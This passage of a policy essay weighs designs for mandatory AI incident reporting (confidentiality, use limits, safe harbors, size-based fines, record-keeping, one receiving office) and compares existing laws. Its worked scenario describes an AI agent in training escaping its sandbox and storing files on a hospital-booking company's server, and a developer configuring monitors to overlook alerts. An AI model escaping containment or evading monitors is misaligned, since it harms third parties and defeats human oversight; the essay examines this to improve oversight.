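The Frontier Model Forum objects that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. The federal definition has this weakness because it uses the word "significant". Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the definition by regulation as it learns which events matter. Until then, some unnecessary reports seem acceptable, because only a few companies would send them and each would be a few lines long.

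Even a short notice can bring a developer unwelcome attention, because officials who know that something has happened can ask questions or hold up a launch.

### Confidentiality against public scrutiny

Kolt and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets by giving different readers different information. An incident report would describe the hazardous behavior but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. A developer could also send evidence of a dangerous capability to only some agencies.

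When reports are confidential, the public depends on officials, who may have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a September letter to Senate leaders, complaining that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The signatories want independent, mandatory and transparent evaluations. Secrecy can also make an investigation worse. Arnold and Llerena credit outsiders, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, with asking many of the questions that helped people understand the Hugging Face attack.

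Requiring two documents for each incident would remove much of this conflict. An opinion article in Independent Australia proposes standardized public summaries alongside fuller confidential reports for regulators. A summary can explain what went wrong, who noticed, what they did and whether the fix worked, without showing rivals how to build anything.

It is harder to decide whether the summary should name the developer. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing names from the copies sent to other developers and outside experts, but not from the government's copy. They admit that readers may guess the name anyway, so it would be more honest to publish it on a fixed date, such as 90 days after the first notice. The same public register could list incidents that a company failed to report, marked as such, so that a developer would risk worse publicity by staying silent than by coming forward.

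The override should cover people who need the information sooner to protect themselves, such as the owner of a system that an agent entered or another developer using the same faulty test setup. The October practices already advise developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if those systems were only a route to the final target. They also recommend telling the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

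A developer could have a few hours to object to particular details, but not a veto. An override for anything "in the public interest" would be too unpredictable.

Developers would still face embarrassment under this arrangement. That seems right, because a rule that spared them this would also keep voters from judging how well companies and officials had handled an accident.

### Use limits against the duty to act on danger

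A candid report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when. Hoefer points out that such a report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. A use limit would bar officials from using the report for certain purposes, such as seeking fines.

Large developers already accept limits on how they use each other's information. Under a March 2025 agreement, members of the Frontier Model Forum may use shared information only for listed safety purposes, such as detecting threats, evaluating models and preparing for incidents. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements, but its brief gives no examples.

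The Super Intelligence Force has announced no comparable limit. In his October interview, Jay Clayton asked for dialogue that is "candid and comprehensive", but he also described the government as the cop on the beat, according to MeriTalk. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also helps lead the force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, has said that it will work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *How the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI safety*. A company that reports an accident to this group may reasonably fear that it is helping to build a case against itself.

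But no promise should stop a government from acting on a serious danger. If officials learned from a report that a public model could help an amateur shut down a power grid, they would have to do something about the model. A workable limit would therefore bar officials from using a report as evidence when seeking a fine for the accident it describes, but still let them use it to warn victims, inspect the developer or temporarily restrict a model.

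The limit should also protect only the report, not the facts in it, so that a prosecutor who obtained the same facts from a witness or a victim's server could still use them. Otherwise a company could keep damaging facts out of court by reporting them.

This would reassure developers about fines but not about restrictions, which can cost them much more. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, though it paid no fine. Clear procedures would help somewhat. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staff member complained that month that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a powerful model approved. A law could state the grounds for an emergency restriction, limit how long it lasts and guarantee a hearing. Senate negotiators have discussed letting companies challenge such decisions in federal court, according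 to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

Even with these protections, a developer whose model is too dangerous to sell has a reason to hide the danger, because officials cannot promise not to restrict such a model. Officials therefore have to rely on penalties and a good chance of detection.

### Leniency for prompt and complete reports

Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbors modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation. A developer that must compensate its victims still has a reason to be careful, despite critics' objection that leniency rewards carelessness.

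If a safe harbor covered only complete reports, a company might delay reporting while it investigated, because a single missing fact could remove its protection. Officials should instead judge each report by what the company's staff knew when they sent it, and excuse honest mistakes that the company promptly corrects. Cruise's written reports would have failed this test because they left out facts its staff already knew.

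In the United States, a safe harbor may remove less liability than developers expect. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal hacking law applies only when someone intentionally gained unauthorized access, which is hard to prove if an agent acted on its own. State lawsuits such as California's case against OpenAI are a more realistic threat. Even if federal agencies promised leniency, a state could still sue, so Congress or the states would need to write the safe harbor into law.

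### Penalties that rise with company size

A fixed fine can ruin a startup but mean almost nothing to a large developer. For a hypothetical company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The European Union's maximum of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $600 million.

Kolt and colleagues also recommend penalties for negligently misleading reports. A company that could be fined for a careless report has a reason to make sure the person writing it has heard from the engineers, which did not happen at Cruise.

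Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small company can build a hazardous model, and a developer owned by a conglomerate might face a fine based partly on its parent's advertising sales. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million addresses the problem of small companies because it doesn't depend on revenue. A conglomerate has less reason to complain, because the parent can decide how much its AI division spends on monitoring and reporting.

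Large fines can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Legislators can reduce this effect by reserving the largest fines for false statements and hidden incidents, and fining a company much less for a report that arrives a day late. They would still need a rule about how thoroughly a developer must look for problems.

### A minimum of testing and record-keeping

Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments so that developers don't skip them. The October practices are the most detailed American template. According to National Law Review, they advise developers to assess risks before a training run and to keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. They also advise developers to preserve, after an incident, the model's weights and a record of any actions their safeguards blocked, as far as investigators need them.

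These records would cost money to store, and they could help the company's opponents in court. A National Law Review article notes that the practices do not address legal privilege, which keeps confidential communications between clients and lawyers out of court. It advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That advice is sensible, but following it could keep the most revealing analysis from regulators.

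A law could require developers to hand over logs and technical findings while leaving legal advice private. American attorney-client privilege generally protects what a client tells a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. A company could still put its frankest conclusions in a memo to its lawyers, so there would be disputes over where technical findings end and legal advice begins.

Developers might also object that any fixed list of tests will soon be out of date. An agency with power to make regulations could revise the list. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is already planning further work on logs and evidence from AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Arnold and Llerena also cite METR's argument that reporting on a regular schedule would save time and reduce the pressure to rush assessments before a launch.

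Somebody has to check that the tests took place. Kupor has raised the possibility of outside auditors who report to a company's board, while officials could still verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The groups that signed the ARI letter want the law to require independent audits, because a company can limit an audit it volunteered for.

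### One office that confirms receipt

A developer loses time working out whom to tell, and its message may then go unread, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did. A single office that passes reports on would reduce both risks. Moran's bill would have the Department of Commerce receive reports. The Frontier Model Forum is wary of broad reporting duties, but it also warns that information fails to reach the people who need it when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it.

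A time-stamped receipt would let the developer prove that it had met its deadline and qualified for the safe harbor. It would also prevent officials from later claiming that they had never heard about the incident, and the law could give them their own deadline for warning victims.

A single office would also be an attractive target for thieves, and its staff could not be experts in everything. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients of reports in their fields. The office could address both concerns by sending each agency only the relevant part of a report and storing as little as possible.

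Governments would also have to decide whether the office that receives reports should be a regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* considers this distinction in its review of nine reporting systems. Pilots are willing to report to NASA, which cannot punish them, and this supports using an agency without enforcement powers. But such an agency would have to forward urgent reports to one that can restrict a model, so it could not shield developers from regulators entirely.

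A single federal office would not end duplicate reporting, because a developer might still have to report to three states and the EU. Reuters reports that Senate negotiators have considered blocking states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The ARI letter asks Congress to let states go beyond the federal minimum. A common form that every authority accepts would save developers work whether or not Congress limits state enforcement.

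### Which features the laws already have

No law in the table has all seven features. "None known" means that published descriptions of the rule mention no such feature.

| Feature | California SB 53 (in force) | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | EU rules (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice, then full report | Short report only | Short report only | Short report only | Yes, for companies that sign the code of practice |
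| Confidentiality with a stated override | Partly: closed to records requests, but officials may share reports | Partly: closed to records requests, but officials may share reports | Partly: closed to some records requests | Yes: an overriding public interest can justify release |
| Use limits | None known | None known | None known | Partly: a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
| Safe harbor | None known | None known | None known | None known |
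| Penalties that rise with size | No | None known | No | Yes |
| Tests and records | Partly: assessments of internal use, and some records kept for five years | Partly: assessments of internal use | Partly: independent audits from 2028 | Yes: Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models and document adversarial tests |
| One office that confirms receipt | Partly: one office except in urgent cases; no receipt known | Partly: state authorities; no receipt known | Partly: state authorities; no receipt known | Partly: AI Office, sometimes with national authorities; no receipt known |

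The state laws mainly make reporting less risky for developers by keeping reports confidential. The EU does more to make silence risky, through larger fines and a duty to test. None of these laws reduces penalties for developers that come forward.

The federal and Australian plans are less settled:

| Plan or guidance | Status | Features described so far | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
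| Process that Emil Michael is designing for the Super Intelligence Force | Unfinished in November; the force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027 | A 12-month limit on liability for cyber incidents, which the force has urged | Almost everything else |
| October practices of NIST, the NSA and CISA | Published on 16 October; voluntary | Tests, records, reports after an incident, and named federal recipients | No fixed deadline, use limit, safe harbor or penalty known |
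| Australian mandatory regime | Under consideration in October | None | The whole design |
| Senate disclosure measure | Reported in September; not law by late November | Enforcement by the FTC | Most details |
| House AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in June; not law by late November | Notice within seven days, later supplements, protection for sensitive information, one recipient | No safe harbor or size-based penalty known; allows sharing with law enforcement |

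The Senate is discussing more than one proposal. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on the measure that the FTC would enforce. *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. This may be the same measure.

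A separate group of senators has been negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. In September, Reuters described the bill as unlikely to pass because President Trump had suggested that existing law was enough.

The House bill is the most specific federal plan for incident reports, but it could worry developers. It would allow Commerce to share reports with law enforcement and require the department to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Congress may need such prompt notice, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

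### One incident under a rule with all seven features

Suppose a law requires a developer to send five basic facts within 24 hours after any employee has good reason to think an agent has broken its limits. The developer must also report any further victim within 24 hours of finding it, and send a full report within 30 days of the first notice. Its staff must read serious alerts within 12 hours and keep all logs for a year.

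One office receives the reports and publishes a summary after 90 days. It keeps the reports themselves confidential unless someone needs a warning. Officials cannot use a report to seek a fine for the accident it describes, and a developer that reports promptly and honestly is not fined for the accident at all, though it must still compensate victims. Hiding an incident or lying about it can cost a developer 3 percent of its annual revenue.

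Just after midnight on a Tuesday, an AI agent in training finds a gap in its sandbox and stores files on a server belonging to a company that books hospital appointments. The developer plans to release a related model at 9 a.m. on Friday.

| Time since the escape | What happens | How the developer could still gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | A monitor records an alert | It could have set the monitor to rate few alerts as serious, so that nobody has to read this one soon |
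| 9 hours | An engineer reads the alert and stops the agent, which starts the 24-hour limit | It could call the event "unexplained traffic" and deny having good reason to suspect an escape |
| 14 hours | The developer sends the five facts and gets a receipt | Very little, since the notice is short and secures the safe harbor |
| 15 hours | The office warns the booking company, which removes the files | No obvious way |
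| 30 hours | Engineers searching the logs find two more victims from the previous week | It could have postponed the search until after the launch |
| 34 hours | A safety researcher writes in a memo that Friday's model would probably do the same | It could encourage staff to discuss such fears only on calls |
| 50 hours | The developer reports both victims, blames a sandbox fault and leaves out the memo | It avoids questions about Friday's model |
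| 81 hours | The model goes on sale | It earns money that a delay would have cost |
| 30 days after the first notice | The full report includes the memo | Most of the gain from the launch is already secure |

The rule works fairly well for the escape itself. The logs show what the engineer saw after nine hours, so hiding the incident would be risky, and a five-line notice protects the company from a fine.

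It works less well for the memo. The developer has met every deadline, but officials learn what its researcher expected only after the model has been on sale for 27 days. Blaming the sandbox was shading, because the developer knew of a reason to think the problem went beyond it.

This gap would narrow if the form for updates asked directly whether anyone working on safety expects another model, released or close to release, to behave in the same way. The developer would then have to disclose the memo or lie. If its revenue were $20 billion and a delay would cost $100 million, lying would be cheaper only if the developer put its chance of paying the maximum fine below about one in six. It should expect a higher chance than that if the memo is in its files and auditors are reading them.

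The question would not help if the researcher had spoken only on a call and the company denied it. An investigator could interview the staff. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has recommended an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. Auditors could also stage escapes to test whether the monitor was set to overlook them. But an agency that investigates only significant incidents would depend partly on the developer's own report to decide which ones are significant.
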